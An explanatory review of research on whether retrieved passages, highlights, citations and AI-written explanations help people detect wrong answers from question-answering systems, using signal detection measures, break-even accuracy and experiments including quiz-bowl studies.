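# Highlighted evidence and cited sources as aids for catching wrong answers from question-answering systems

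## How answers come with evidence, and how error-catching is measured

A question-answering system is a program that takes a question in ordinary language and returns an answer. Voice assistants, search engines and chatbots all do this, and all make mistakes. Designers therefore often attach evidence to the answer, such as a passage from a document, a highlighted phrase, a quotation, or a citation that the user can follow. They hope the evidence will help people accept right answers and reject wrong ones. Researchers have tested this in experiments since about 2018 and found that evidence sometimes helps people notice an error and sometimes makes the error easier to believe.

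In an experiment by González, Bansal and colleagues (2020), reported in *Human Evaluation of Spoken vs. Visual Explanations for Open-Domain QA*, a system was asked how many teams play in the National League of Major League Baseball. It answered 30, with a stated confidence of 60 percent, and gave a sentence from Wikipedia as evidence. According to that sentence, 30 teams play in the National League and the American League together, 15 in each. A careful reader could therefore have seen that the right answer was 15 without knowing anything about baseball, but many participants accepted 30. The researchers attribute this to the sentence's opening words, which closely match the wording of the question.

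Other errors are harder to catch because the evidence is irrelevant to the question rather than in conflict with the answer. For the patron saint of adoptive parents, the system returned Saint Anthony of Padua and a sentence about his birth name and his life as a Portuguese friar, which did not mention adoption. González and colleagues attributed 60 to 65% of participants' mistakes to merely plausible evidence of this kind and another 30 to 35% to overlapping words, though only one annotator classified the mistakes.

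### Where the evidence comes from

The baseball answer came from a system with two parts, a *retriever* and a *reader*. The system cuts Wikipedia into passages of 100 tokens (words or pieces of words). One neural network turns each passage into a long list of numbers, and another does the same for the question. The retriever multiplies the two lists entry by entry, adds up the products to score the passage, and passes the highest-scoring passages to the reader. The reader scores each passage and each short stretch of text, or *span*, within it. González and colleagues multiplied those two scores and took the span with the highest product as the answer.

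An answer of this sort always appears word for word in its passage, because the system copied it from there. A person therefore can't judge whether "30" is right just by finding it in the sentence about baseball, and has to check what there are 30 of.

Language models write their answers instead of copying them. In *retrieval-augmented generation*, a search step fetches documents for the question, and the model composes an answer with those documents in its input. The model may merge several documents, drop a qualification, or add something that none of them contains, so checking the answer against the source can reveal errors. In *Attribution, Citation, and Quotation*, Schreieder, Schopf and Färber (2025) surveyed 134 papers on generating text with evidence. They found that 58% of the methods that draw on outside documents retrieve them before writing. They add that retrieval alone does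 not produce references, so developers have to build in a way to link statements to the documents.

Another 18% of those methods answer first and search for sources afterwards. Saxena, Padia and colleagues (2025), in *Generation-Time vs. Post-hoc Citation*, distinguish citations that a model produces as it writes from citations that a second pass adds to a finished draft. They found that the second pass generally covered more of the relevant sources, while citing during writing was more precise when the task was to verify single claims. The order also matters to the person checking, because a source added afterwards may support a sentence but cannot show where the sentence came from. A search that starts from the wording of a wrong answer may well turn up a document that resembles that answer.

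### What the reader has to do

An *evidence passage* is text from a document, placed beside the answer. The reader has to read it, find the relevant part, and decide whether the answer follows. This takes time, but the reader also sees the surrounding words, such as the "15 teams in each league" that reveals the baseball error.

A *highlight* marks the words or sentences that supposedly matter for the answer. This saves the reader some searching, but it also gives them a reason to skip everything else. If a program had highlighted only "A total of 30 teams play in the National League", the wrong answer would have looked more convincing than it did in the plain sentence. A *quotation* removes the surrounding text, so readers who want the context have to go back to the document.

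With a *citation*, readers see none of the source until they open it, which they may never do. In-text citations are still the usual choice, appearing in 62% of the papers that Schreieder and colleagues reviewed. They let a reader check an answer claim by claim, but most of the work cites whole documents (43%) or paragraphs (40%), and only 12% cites individual sentences. A reader who opens the source therefore often has to search for the relevant line before judging *support*, meaning whether the source, read in context, matches what the answer attributes to it.

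### Judging what one does not know

People mostly ask questions because they don't know the answer, so they can seldom check a reply against their own knowledge and have to judge it from what is on the screen. Supervisors of AI systems are increasingly in the same position. Laws and ethical guidelines in many countries call for human oversight of AI in high-risk uses. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) treats this oversight as a detection problem, in which the overseer has to pick out inaccurate and unfair outputs from sound ones. An overseer who signs off on answers without being able to tell them apart does not reduce risk, however conscientious they are.

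Experience with a system does not by itself teach people whether to trust its answers. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026), people discussed hard two-option questions on physics, probability and logic with an AI assistant that was always right, right half the time, or always wrong. When participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, they followed the reliable assistant 67% of the time and the unreliable one 21%. Without that feedback, the always-wrong assistant persuaded them 48% of the time and the always-right one 38%. Students in a preliminary test had scored 47% on these questions, about the same as guessing, so participants had little knowledge to weigh against the advice. The study is a fair model of people who cannot check an answer, but readers with a good passage in front of them have an easier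 task.

### Two kinds of mistake

*Over-reliance* means accepting a wrong AI answer, and *under-reliance* means rejecting a correct one. *Error detection*, as used here, requires avoiding both, since a reader who rejects every answer never over-relies but also rejects all the correct ones.

Under-reliance on AI is often a larger problem than over-reliance, though discussions tend to focus on over-reliance. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) analysed ten datasets on tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer and spotting deepfakes. When people disagreed with an AI system that was right, they switched to its answer in only 34% of cases, but they kept their own correct judgement in 80% of cases where the system was wrong. *AI, Take the Wheel* (Gor, Sung and colleagues, 2026) ran quiz matches with mixed teams of people and AI systems, and recorded each team's own guess before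 revealing the AI suggestions. Teams passed up helpful suggestions more often (3.9%) than they were misled by bad ones (1.7%). But the people in both studies could attempt the task unaided, whereas someone with no answer of their own has no alternative to the AI's.

Let H be the share of correct answers that a person accepts, and F the share of wrong answers that the person accepts. The rate of over-reliance is F, and the rate of under-reliance is 1 − H. Dividing by the wrong total can hide an increase in over-reliance. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) asked high-school graduates to judge AI answers to science and mathematics problems that were mostly too hard for them. Some participants saw only the answer, and others also saw an explanation that argued for it. With the explanation, H rose from 60.4% to 74.0%, and F rose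 from 54.2% to 58.0%. Palod and colleagues also calculated *false trust*, the share of accepted answers that were wrong. It fell from 47.3% to 43.9%, even though people accepted more wrong answers, because their acceptance of correct answers rose by more.

### Discernment and acceptance tendency

Many aids raise H and F together, so researchers need to distinguish better judgement from greater willingness to accept answers. They can do this with signal detection theory, which psychologists first applied to tasks such as hearing a faint tone. Suppose that the reader finds each answer, together with its evidence, more or less convincing. Correct answers are more convincing on average, but both correct and wrong answers vary, so a graph of how convincing they are has two overlapping bell curves. The reader accepts any answer that passes some threshold. If the threshold drops, the reader accepts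 more correct answers and more wrong ones. The reader can accept more of the correct answers and fewer of the wrong ones only if the curves move apart.

*Discernment* is the distance between the two curves, and *acceptance tendency* is the position of the threshold. The formulas that Stanislaw and Todorov (1999), in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*, explain for general use become, for accepting and rejecting answers:

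d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −(z(H) + z(F)) / 2

The function z turns a share into the point on a standard bell curve that has that share of the curve below it, measured in standard deviations from the middle. Half of the curve lies below the middle, so z(50%) is 0. About 84% lies below the point one standard deviation above the middle, so z(84%) is about 1, and by symmetry z(16%) is about −1. When d′ is 0, the person accepts wrong answers as often as correct ones. A negative c means that the person leans towards accepting answers, and a positive c means that they lean towards rejecting them.

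The percentage of right decisions depends on both how well readers can tell correct answers from wrong ones and their threshold for accepting an answer. Suppose one reader accepts 84% of correct answers and 16% of wrong ones, while another accepts 93% and 31%. If half of the answers are correct, the first reader decides rightly 84% of the time and the second 81%. Yet both have a d′ of about 2, which means they can tell correct answers from wrong ones equally well. Their scores differ because the second reader has a lower threshold.

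The threshold can also shift while accuracy stays the same. In *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, Benk and Miller (2026) gave 290 people word puzzles and asked them to decide whether a theme was present. Some participants also received recommendations from an AI system that was right 70% of the time. Neither accuracy nor d′ differed detectably between the groups, but a recommendation alone lowered the threshold, c, by 0.19, and a recommendation with an explanation lowered it by 0.34. In this study, c measures how readily people reported a theme, which is slightly different from how readily they accepted the AI's advice. Participants who knew more about the task had better discernment, but their thresholds were no different.

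These measures assume that both curves are bell-shaped and equally wide. Stanislaw and Todorov warn that researchers cannot test this assumption with simple yes-or-no decisions, and that d′ changes with the threshold when the assumption fails. Also, if someone accepts every correct answer or no wrong ones, z has no finite value for that rate, and the researcher has to adjust the rate slightly before calculating d′ and c. So it is best to report H and F alongside d′ and c.

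### Break-even accuracy

When an aid makes people accept more of everything, it may still improve their decisions overall. Whether it does depends on how often the system is right. Take an invented aid that raises H from 80% to 90% and F from 40% to 60%:

| | Without the aid | With the aid |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers accepted (H) | 80% | 90% |
| Wrong answers accepted (F) | 40% | 60% |
| Right decisions if half the answers are correct | 70% | 65% |
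| Right decisions if nine in ten are correct | 78% | 85% |

The same people with the same aid do worse in one case and better in the other. Their ability to tell right answers from wrong ones hardly changes, with d′ falling from 1.09 to 1.03. Nearly all of the effect is on their tendency to accept answers, with c going from −0.29 to −0.77.

The tipping point is easy to derive. Let p be the share of the system's answers that are correct. The share of right decisions is

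pH + (1 − p)(1 − F),

since a person decides rightly by accepting a correct answer or rejecting a wrong one. Call the rise in H the gain, G, and the rise in F the loss, L. The aid adds pG right decisions and costs (1 − p)L of them. The two are equal when

p = L / (L + G).

This is the *break-even accuracy*, which in the example is 20 / (20 + 10), or 67%. The aid improves decisions overall if the system is right more often than that, and makes them worse if it is right less often. Anyone can calculate the break-even accuracy for a published experiment using only the acceptance rates with and without the aid.

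Passing the break-even point is a modest achievement, though. When nine in ten answers are correct, a person who accepts every answer unread catches no errors but still decides correctly 90% of the time, compared with 85% in the table. If overall accuracy were the only goal, there would be no reason to have the person in the table check answers.

The usual argument for checking answers is that some mistakes do more harm than others. If accepting a wrong answer does five times the harm of rejecting a correct one, the loss counts five times as much, and the break-even accuracy becomes 100 / (100 + 10), or 91%. The aid now does slight harm even with a system that is right 90% of the time.

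*Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026), a framework for testing how well people work with AI, gives a general rule for when a checker should flag a statement. The checker should require stronger signs of error when more of the statements are true or when false alarms do more harm, and can act on weaker signs when missed errors do more harm. If nine in ten answers are correct and a false alarm does as much harm as a missed error, a checker should reject an answer only if what they see is at least nine times as likely for a wrong answer as for a correct one. Berger and colleagues similarly conclude that leaning towards accepting advice helps when the AI system is more accurate than the person, but can hurt when the person is more accurate.

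This makes laboratory results hard to apply in practice. González and colleagues and Palod and colleagues both arranged for exactly half of the AI answers to be correct, which is sensible for measuring discernment because nobody can do well by accepting everything. González and colleagues also paid participants 15 cents for accepting a correct answer, took away 15 cents for accepting a wrong one, and gave nothing for a rejection, so accepting was worthwhile whenever an answer was more likely right than wrong. Few systems in use are right half the time, and few real decisions have such even stakes. H and F are more useful than a single accuracy figure to someone choosing an interface, because that person can combine them with their own value for p and their own judgment of how much each kind of error matters. However, H and F may change once people learn how reliable the system is.

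### Why asking people is not enough

In a study by González and colleagues, people's ratings of how helpful the information was only partly tracked their accuracy, though asking people whether they trust a system or found its evidence helpful is much easier than measuring accuracy. At least 80% of participants called the information helpful in every group that received a confidence score or a piece of evidence, and the ratings hardly differed between these groups. Accuracy differed more, at 68.1% with a spoken confidence score and 75.6% when a spoken sentence of evidence was added. The most effective format, a full passage on screen, also had the highest ratings, with close to 90% of participants finding it helpful and accuracy reaching 77.6%. But half of the people who received only the bare answer also said that it had helped them decide.

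The helpfulness ratings in Palod and colleagues' study were misleading. Participants found the one-sided explanation helpful in 83% of cases, more than any other kind, yet they also accepted the most wrong answers with it. An explanation that argued both for and against the answer was rated helpful less often, at 72.4%, but F fell to 46.9%. Each group had only 25 people, so a difference of a few points in F could be chance. The contrast was starker among people who saw the model's long written reasoning. When they called it helpful, they accepted 86.7% of the answers and judged 55.8% correctly, compared with 66.7% judged correctly when they called it unhelpful. Palod and colleagues caution against crediting the explanations for this difference, since most of the answers with reasoning rated unhelpful were wrong, so people's distrust happened to be correct.

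Trust differs slightly from helpfulness. *Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026) defines trust as a willingness to rely on something, whereas reliance is what a person actually does. Among the 208 crowdworkers in its fact-checking experiment, those who reported more trust in the AI system tended to use its explanations more, and those who reported less tended to rely on the underlying evidence. A trust rating may therefore indicate how someone checked an answer, but it does not show whether they caught the mistakes. People may also follow advice they do not much trust, for instance to avoid responsibility for the decision. Even a perfect measure of trust would concern the system as a whole, while error detection concerns individual answers, so someone could have good reason to trust a system that is right nine times in ten and still accept each of its mistakes.

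## Retrieved passages as new information for the reader

Explanations of AI answers have a poor record of helping people catch mistakes, but in several experiments passages from documents did help. González and colleagues suggest that passages help because they give the reader new information. Most explanations point to material the person already has, such as the words of a review they are reading. A retrieved passage contains facts from outside the question, so people who don't know the answer can check the system's reply against them. The idea is plausible, but González and colleagues proposed it afterward as a guess at why their experiment had succeeded where others had failed. They had not designed the experiment to test it.

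### Explanations without new facts

In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) recruited 1,626 crowdworkers. Some judged whether beer or book reviews were positive or negative, and others answered multiple-choice logic questions from the LSAT, the admission test for American law schools. An AI system recommended an answer each time.

Bansal and colleagues chose the items so that the system was about as accurate as an unaided person, at 84% on the reviews and 65% on the logic questions. Earlier studies had mostly used systems that were much more accurate than people. In one, on fake hotel reviews, people alone scored 51%, the AI system 87%, and people working with the system 75%. Anything that makes people defer to a system like that will raise their scores, even if they can't tell when it is wrong.

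For the reviews, the explanation highlighted either the words that had most influenced the system or a phrase that one of the researchers had picked. For the logic questions, it was an argument of one or two sentences, condensed from a test-preparation book. The book explained only the correct options, so the researchers wrote supporting arguments for the wrong ones in the same tone. A comparison group saw the recommendation with a confidence score and no explanation.

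The explanations made no detectable difference to overall accuracy on any of the three tasks. On beer reviews, people scored 89% when shown only the system's confidence and 88% when also shown highlights for the recommended answer. On beer reviews and logic questions, explaining only the recommended answer made people more accurate when the system was right and less accurate when it was wrong. But on book reviews, people did about 5 points better on the system's mistakes. Most of those mistakes were on reviews that nearly everyone could judge unaided, and Bansal and colleagues suspect that participants who had seen the system make such mistakes began to ignore its recommendations.

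Beer reviews and LSAT questions fit the new-information argument well enough. Highlighting part of a beer review tells readers nothing they could not have read for themselves, and an LSAT question already contains every fact needed to answer it. Bansal and colleagues drew a related lesson, that explanations should be "informative, instead of just convincing".

### Wikipedia evidence, heard and read

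González and colleagues used questions that people had typed into Google, with answers from Wikipedia. They assigned 75 people to each of seven conditions and asked each person to accept or reject 40 answers, half of them wrong. Five groups listened to a synthetic voice and two read from a screen. Every group that received evidence also received the system's confidence and the title of the Wikipedia article.

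The confidence score was a serious competitor, because the researchers had calibrated it. A neural network's raw scores often translate into probabilities that are too high or too low. González and colleagues therefore divided the scores by a constant before converting them, which pulls the probabilities closer together or pushes them apart, and fitted the constant so that the stated confidence better matched how often the system was right. The shares of right decisions were as follows:

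| Given with the answer | Spoken | On screen |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 57.2% | not tested |
| Confidence | 68.1% | not tested |
| Confidence and a written summary of the evidence | 71.3% | not tested |
| Confidence and one sentence | 75.6% | 74.7% |
| Confidence and the whole paragraph | 70.4% | 77.6% |

The cleanest comparison is between the spoken confidence score alone and the same score followed by one sentence of evidence. Adding the sentence raised accuracy by 7.5 points and reduced the share of wrong answers people accepted from 40% to 34%. Because half the answers were correct, accuracy is the average of H and 1 − F, so H must have risen from about 76% to about 85%. Discernment, d′, therefore rose from roughly 1.0 to 1.5, while the acceptance tendency, c, changed little (from −0.23 to −0.32). In this experiment, unlike in Bansal and colleagues', evidence mostly made people better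 at telling right answers from wrong ones.

More information did not always help, though. The paragraph took 30 to 40 seconds to hear, against about 15 for the sentence, and listeners who got the paragraph did no better than chance variation would allow over those who heard only the confidence score. Nearly 65% of them found it too long. On screen, the same paragraph gave the best result of all, and over 85% found its length right. Readers can skip and go back, and they needed a median of 16 seconds per question where listeners needed 45. The spoken summary, which packed material from the paragraph into the length of a sentence, had no clear advantage over confidence either. New information evidently has to arrive in a form that people can take in. (The gap between the sentence and the paragraph on screen is too small to mean much.)

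### Why people still accepted wrong answers

Even with the paragraph on screen, people accepted 30% of the wrong answers. In each condition, most of their mistakes were on about 50 questions, and around 40 of those questions were the same across conditions. This suggests that the mistakes had more to do with the evidence than with careless participants.

The most common cause was evidence that seemed plausible but was irrelevant to the question. For example, the system named Saint Anthony of Padua as the patron saint of adoptive parents. The supporting passage gave his birth name and religious order, which were new to most readers but didn't show whether the answer was right. The passage looked relevant because it was about a saint, and to reject the answer, readers had to notice that the passage never mentioned adoption. People who accepted the answer gave the passage more weight than the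 system's stated confidence of only 37%. With 15 cents won or lost on each accepted answer, accepting one with a 37% chance of being right loses about 4 cents on average.

The second cause was word overlap, as in the sentence about baseball teams, which did contain the right answer. González and colleagues point out that the model and the participants made the same mistake here. This is probably because the system selects passages that resemble the question, so when resemblance leads to a wrong answer, the reader sees the passage that caused the error. Readers therefore don't see a random sample of wrong answers, since each comes with the text that scored highest in its favour.

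Prior belief accounted for only 3 to 5% of the errors. In one case, the system was asked where in the body the longest bone is and answered "femur", with 17% confidence. That is the bone's name, not its location, but people who knew that the femur is the longest bone could easily think the answer was correct.

### What the choice of questions did to the result

González and colleagues cleaned up their questions before the experiment, and some of the cleaning favoured evidence. They removed questions that the system had answered correctly but with a passage that didn't justify the answer. One removed question was who plays Oscar in *The Office*. The system correctly answered Oscar Nuñez, but the passage only described him as a Cuban-American actor and comedian.

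González and colleagues removed correct answers that their passages did not support, so rejecting every unsupported answer worked perfectly in the experiment. In ordinary use, the same rule would reject some correct answers, so under-reliance would be higher. The researchers say that unsupported correct answers were less common than properly supported ones, but they don't give a number. They also removed answers of the wrong type, such as a place where the question asked for a date. This made the task harder, because nearly anyone could have caught those answers without evidence.

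As the empty cells in the table show, no participant saw a confidence score on screen without evidence, so the 9.5-point gap between the on-screen paragraph and spoken confidence mixes the effect of evidence with the effect of reading instead of listening. Evidence also always came with a confidence score and the name of Wikipedia, so the experiment did not measure the effect of a passage without either. The improvement from the spoken sentence still holds despite these limitations, though part of it may come from the cleaned-up questions.

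### New information or easier checking?

Fok and Weld (2023) argue instead, in *In Search of Verifiability*, that an explanation helps people decide only to the extent that it lets them verify the answer, whether or not its content is new. In their main example, an AI system reports that there is a way through a maze and explains its answer by drawing a line from the entrance to the exit. The line adds no outside facts, since the whole maze was visible from the start. But following the line is far quicker than searching the maze, so the person can catch a false path at once and save their effort for the mazes where the system failed.

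On this view, passages help with factual questions because the reader can check the answer against them. If the question is where Albert Einstein was born, a passage that places his birth in Ulm settles it, provided that the source is trustworthy. Highlights on a film review do not settle whether the review is positive. Fok and Weld imagine a review that opens with praise for the special effects and ends in disappointment. A system that highlights the praise gives a believable reason for wrongly judging the review positive.

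Fok and Weld also sorted published experiments by whether the explanations let people verify the AI system's answers. In all five studies where they judged that the explanations did, including that of González and colleagues and one on quiz bowl, people with AI help outperformed both the AI system and people alone. In the other studies, people with AI help either did not outperform both or did so just as well without explanations. The pattern is striking, but Fok and Weld sorted the studies themselves, already knowing the results. The AI system was also easy to outperform in González and colleagues' experiment, where accepting every answer would have scored 50%.

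The verification account explains the Saint Anthony case better than the new-information account does, because it shows why a passage full of unfamiliar facts can be useless. It also covers the deleted question about *The Office*. Fok and Weld note that checking is often one-sided, because a broken path through a maze does not prove that there is no other way out. Similarly, an answer may still be true even if the passage fails to support it.

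A recent experiment suggests that explanations can help people even when they add no new facts. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026) tested people on LSAT questions with answers from ChatGPT-5, reusing the expert explanations of Bansal and colleagues. They chose questions so that 60% of the AI's answers were correct. People scored 48.5% when they saw only the AI's answer and 47.0% when they also saw its probabilities. Scores were higher with explanations, at 55.5% for those written by experts and 72.5% for those written by the model. With the model's explanations, people agreed with 89.2% of its correct answers. When the model was wrong, they found the right answer 47.5% of the time, compared with 27.5% when they saw only its answer.

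No document was involved, so whatever helped these people was in the reasoning. Perhaps a full argument gives readers steps to check, while the expert explanations, at two sentences or fewer, gave them little to check. This is a guess, and each group had only 20 people, who each saw four wrong answers. On visual puzzles in the same paper, people with model-written explanations recovered from 16.2% of the AI's errors, the lowest figure of any group, although the differences there could be due to chance. Still, the LSAT result is too large to ignore, and it suggests that new information is only one way to make an answer checkable. For questions of fact, it is usually the most important way, because readers who don't know the fact have nothing else to check the answer against.

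### Passages compared with written explanations

Once language models could write fluent explanations from retrieved documents, it was unclear whether people still needed to read the documents themselves. Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, asked 80 crowdworkers, 16 in each of five groups, to judge 20 claims as true or false. Other people had written the claims from Wikipedia to fool readers, and verifying each claim required at least two sentences from Wikipedia.

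One group saw only the claims. A second saw the top ten Wikipedia paragraphs from a search. A third saw a short explanation that ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) wrote from those paragraphs, including its verdict on the claim. A fourth saw two ChatGPT explanations side by side, one for the claim and one against. The last saw both the paragraphs and the single explanation.

People scored 59% with no help, 73% with passages and 74% with the explanation. The explanation was much faster, at 1.0 minutes per claim against 2.5 for the passages. On those figures it looks like the better tool. But ChatGPT's verdict was wrong for 22% of the claims, and Si and colleagues split the results accordingly:

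| Shown with the claim | Accuracy where ChatGPT's explanation was right | Accuracy where it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 61% | 49% |
| Ten passages | 79% | 54% |
| Explanation | 87% | 35% |
| Explanations for both sides | 73% | 56% |
| Passages and explanation | 87% | 43% |

The columns sort the claims by whether the single explanation was right, even for groups that never saw it. When the explanation was wrong, people who read it did worse than people who had no help. Many said it looked convincing, especially when it quoted the passages, or that they knew nothing about the topic and so went along with it.

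The totals for passages and explanations are similar partly because of how often ChatGPT happened to be right. Compared with passages, explanations scored 8 points higher when they were right and 19 points lower when they were wrong, so by the break-even formula the two tie when explanations are right 19 / (19 + 8), or about 70%, of the time. ChatGPT's explanations were right 78% of the time. If it had written them without the retrieved passages, 59.5% would have been right, and people relying on them would probably have done much worse than people reading passages.

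Compared with the single explanation, showing both sides raised accuracy by 21 points where ChatGPT had been wrong but lowered it by 14 points where it had been right. ChatGPT was right far more often than wrong, so the loss outweighed the gain. Weighting the two cases by how often each occurred gives an overall accuracy of about 69%. The problem was that ChatGPT could write good arguments for false claims. For example, one false claim ranked the baseball manager Joe Torre third in all-time wins. The explanation against it correctly ranked him fifth, but the explanation in favour relied on a made-up third-place ranking, and a reader without the source could not tell which to believe.

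### Why passages and explanations together did not help

The group that saw both passages and an explanation was closest to someone who receives an AI answer with its evidence. The group with passages alone saw no AI verdict to accept or reject. People given both spent 2.7 minutes per claim, slightly more than with passages alone, and still agreed with 57% of ChatGPT's wrong verdicts. People who saw only the explanation agreed with 65%, but with 16 people per group the difference may well be due to chance. Overall accuracy with both was about 77% by the same weighting, and Si and colleagues found no significant advantage over passages alone.

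They attribute this to redundancy. ChatGPT had written its explanation from the same ten passages, so it gave the reader a verdict but no new facts. Accuracy was 8 points higher than with passages alone when the verdict was right, and 11 points lower when it was wrong. The study is too small to establish either difference firmly, but both are consistent with readers being more likely to accept the verdict when they saw the explanation.

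Missing evidence explains only some of the failures. The ten passages contained everything needed to check 81.5% of the 200 claims. ChatGPT was right on 80.4% of those claims and 67.6% of the rest, so it gave 44 wrong explanations, and the passages had enough information to correct 32 of them. But readers had to find that information in nearly 1,900 words of Wikipedia text. When people with both the passages and the explanation overruled a wrong explanation, 63.5% of them credited the passages. People who had only the explanation relied mostly on noticing when ChatGPT contradicted itself. For example, it called a claim about the burial of the judge Charles Evans Hughes false and then gave details that confirmed it.

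People could still misjudge an explanation after reading the retrieved passages. Among people who rejected a correct explanation despite having the passages, 38.1% had misinterpreted the evidence and 28.6% had found too little evidence and guessed.

### Later experiments

Self-contradiction also affected reliance in a larger study. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, gave 308 people difficult questions with responses prepared from ChatGPT and Perplexity, an AI search engine. Explanations increased reliance on both correct and incorrect answers, as in Si and colleagues' experiment. But three of the twelve explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves, and people relied on those answers less than on wrong answers with no explanation. Readers can catch contradictions without outside information, but better models may well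 produce fewer of them.

Warren and colleagues ran a similar test of adding explanations to evidence, with about 70 people per group. Everyone could open two evidence documents in the same window as the AI system's verdict on a claim. People given no explanation, just the verdict and a certainty score, used 35.5% of the wrong verdicts. Those given an explanation of the verdict used 39.5%, and those given an explanation of the system's uncertainty used 32.1%. None of these differences was reliable. So explanations again did not detectably help when people had the evidence, though they did no clear harm either, perhaps because they discussed specific lines of the evidence. The experiment had no group without evidence, so we cannot tell how much the documents themselves helped. Participants also rejected a verdict by choosing to "do more research", which is a milder step than declaring it wrong.

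*PageGuide* (2026) tested a browser extension that helps people find information on a web page. With evidence grounded in the page, people correctly judged 86% of correct answers and 70% of wrong ones, compared with 71% and 60% without it. Their ability to tell correct answers from wrong ones (d′) rose from about 0.8 to 1.6, a gain at least as large as the one in González and colleagues' spoken test. People already had the page open, so the evidence probably helped by saving them a search, which again favours easier checking over new information as the explanation.

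*To Believe or Not To Believe* (Irons, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) reports the closest recent counterpart to Si and colleagues' comparison. In the study, 162 people judged details that an AI system had supposedly extracted from articles about endangered animals, such as the location of a study or its main finding, and 30% of the details were wrong. One group had the full article, another had the three paragraphs that best matched the answer's wording, and a third had an explanation by a language model, GPT-OSS:20B. Accuracy was 85.7% with the full article, 83.1% with the paragraphs and 80.8% with the explanation, with no significant difference. Correct decisions took 46, 33 and 25 seconds, respectively.

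Acceptance was another matter. People accepted 71.5% of the details with the full article, 64.7% with the paragraphs and 86.5% with the explanation, when 70% were correct. Combining these rates with the accuracy figures gives approximate values for H and F:

| | Correct answers accepted (H) | Wrong answers accepted (F) |
|---|---|---|
| Full article | 91% | 26% |
| Three paragraphs | 84% | 19% |
| Model's explanation | 98% | 60% |

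Readers of the explanation missed about three times as many errors as readers of the paragraphs. However, all three groups were about equally able to tell correct details from wrong ones (d′ of 2.0, 1.9 and 1.8). Nearly the whole difference came from how readily readers accepted details, with c at about −0.1 for the paragraphs and −1.2 for the explanation. The explanation leads to more correct decisions than the paragraphs when more than about 74% of details are correct. If 90% were correct and these rates held, readers would decide correctly 92% of the time with the explanation and 84% with the paragraphs, but they would still catch only 40% of errors with the explanation, compared with 80% with the paragraphs.

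The study's design probably exaggerated how persuasive the explanations were. Irons and colleagues told participants that a different AI would check each answer and explain whether it was correct, but they had instructed the model to justify the answer. The model sometimes explained why the answer was wrong instead. The design also favored the paragraphs, because every correct detail was somewhere in the article. If the answer was "Alberta, Canada" and the paragraphs described fieldwork in Scotland, the reader could confidently reject it. On the open web, an answer's absence from three paragraphs is much weaker evidence that it is wrong.

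The paragraphs worked less well when the answer drew on several parts of an article, such as a list of threats to a species. People with the paragraphs accepted fewer details in such answers than people with the full article, and were somewhat less accurate, though not reliably so. Irons and colleagues speculate that people preferred to reject what they could not fully confirm in the three paragraphs.

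## How quiz-bowl experts and novices use evidence

In most of the experiments so far, people judged answers to questions they knew little about. Quiz bowl is a trivia game that thousands of students play. Researchers can use it to study people who often know or partly know the answer, and who lose points when they trust a wrong suggestion.

A moderator or a screen presents each question word by word. The question is a series of clues to one answer, ordered from obscure to easy. Any player can interrupt by pressing a buzzer and must then answer. A correct answer earns 10 points, and a wrong interruption loses 5 points. Players therefore have to decide when to answer as well as what to answer. *What Question Answering can Learn from Trivia Nerds* (2019) counts this among the game's advantages over ordinary question sets.

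A correct answer earns 10 points and a wrong one loses 5, so an answer with probability p of being right is worth 10p − 5(1 − p) points on average, which is positive when p is above one third. Waiting brings easier clues, but waiting too long lets an opponent answer first. A player who accepts a computer's wrong suggestion loses 5 points and the chance to answer correctly a few words later.

Question-answering systems easily suggest wrong answers when they have only part of a question. One question contained the words "this author opens Crime and Punishment", and a leading computer system confidently answered Dostoevsky. In the full sentence, the narrator of *Cogwheels*, a story by Ryūnosuke Akutagawa, opens the novel.

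### A search engine as a teammate

In *What can AI do for me?*, Feng and Boyd-Graber (2019) gave each player a computer teammate that suggested answers, while the player decided when to buzz and what to say. The program, which they call a guesser, used a search engine to compare the question so far with Wikipedia pages and old quiz-bowl questions, repeating the search after every four words. It gave more weight to words that are rare elsewhere and guessed the answer attached to the best-matching document. Each guess had a score for how well the document matched. The score was not a probability, but a wide gap between the top two scores usually meant a confident guess.

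The display had three aids that the researchers could switch on or off:

- **Guesses:** the ten best guesses with their scores.
- **Evidence:** short excerpts from the documents behind the top guess.
- **Highlights:** marks on the question words that also mattered in those documents. With the evidence switched on, the matching words in the excerpts lit up too.

Three switches give eight combinations, including one with no help. The program picked a combination at random for each question, favouring those the player had seen less often, so that the researchers could compare each player's results with and without an aid.

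All 160 questions were new to the quiz-bowl community. The experts came from an online forum for quiz-bowl enthusiasts and competed against each other in real time. The novices were crowdworkers who played alone. After removing people who had answered very few questions, Feng and Boyd-Graber had 1,983 records from 30 experts and 600 from 30 novices.

### What the regression measured

Players differ in skill and questions differ in difficulty, so raw percentages could mislead. Feng and Boyd-Graber instead fitted a linear model to each group, roughly of this form:

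chance of a correct answer = baseline + player + question + combination of aids + circumstances

Each player, question and combination of aids has its own coefficient. The circumstances are how much of the question the player had heard and, for experts, how many opponents were playing and how accurate the best of them was. A positive coefficient for an aid means that people answered correctly more often with it, after allowing for the player and the question. To see whether two aids work better together, the researchers compared the coefficient for the pair with the sum of their separate coefficients.

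Evidence helped novices most, and highlights helped experts most. Experts gained extra from having both, but novices did not. For novices, guesses and evidence together helped less than the sum of their separate effects. Feng and Boyd-Graber suspect that novices had too much to take in, since reading an excerpt means looking away from the question while it continues, and that experts know when they can safely look away. A simpler reason may be that the guesses and evidence overlapped, since the evidence panel in the sample display names the top guess, which also appears in the list of guesses.

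The outcome in this analysis is whether the player's own answer was right, which is broader than error detection because a player could ignore the computer and answer from memory. With only highlights switched on, players saw marked words in the question but no suggested answer to accept or reject. Some of the experts' benefit from highlights may therefore have come from noticing a telling clue sooner. The results do not include the acceptance rates H and F, which are needed to calculate how much discernment improved.

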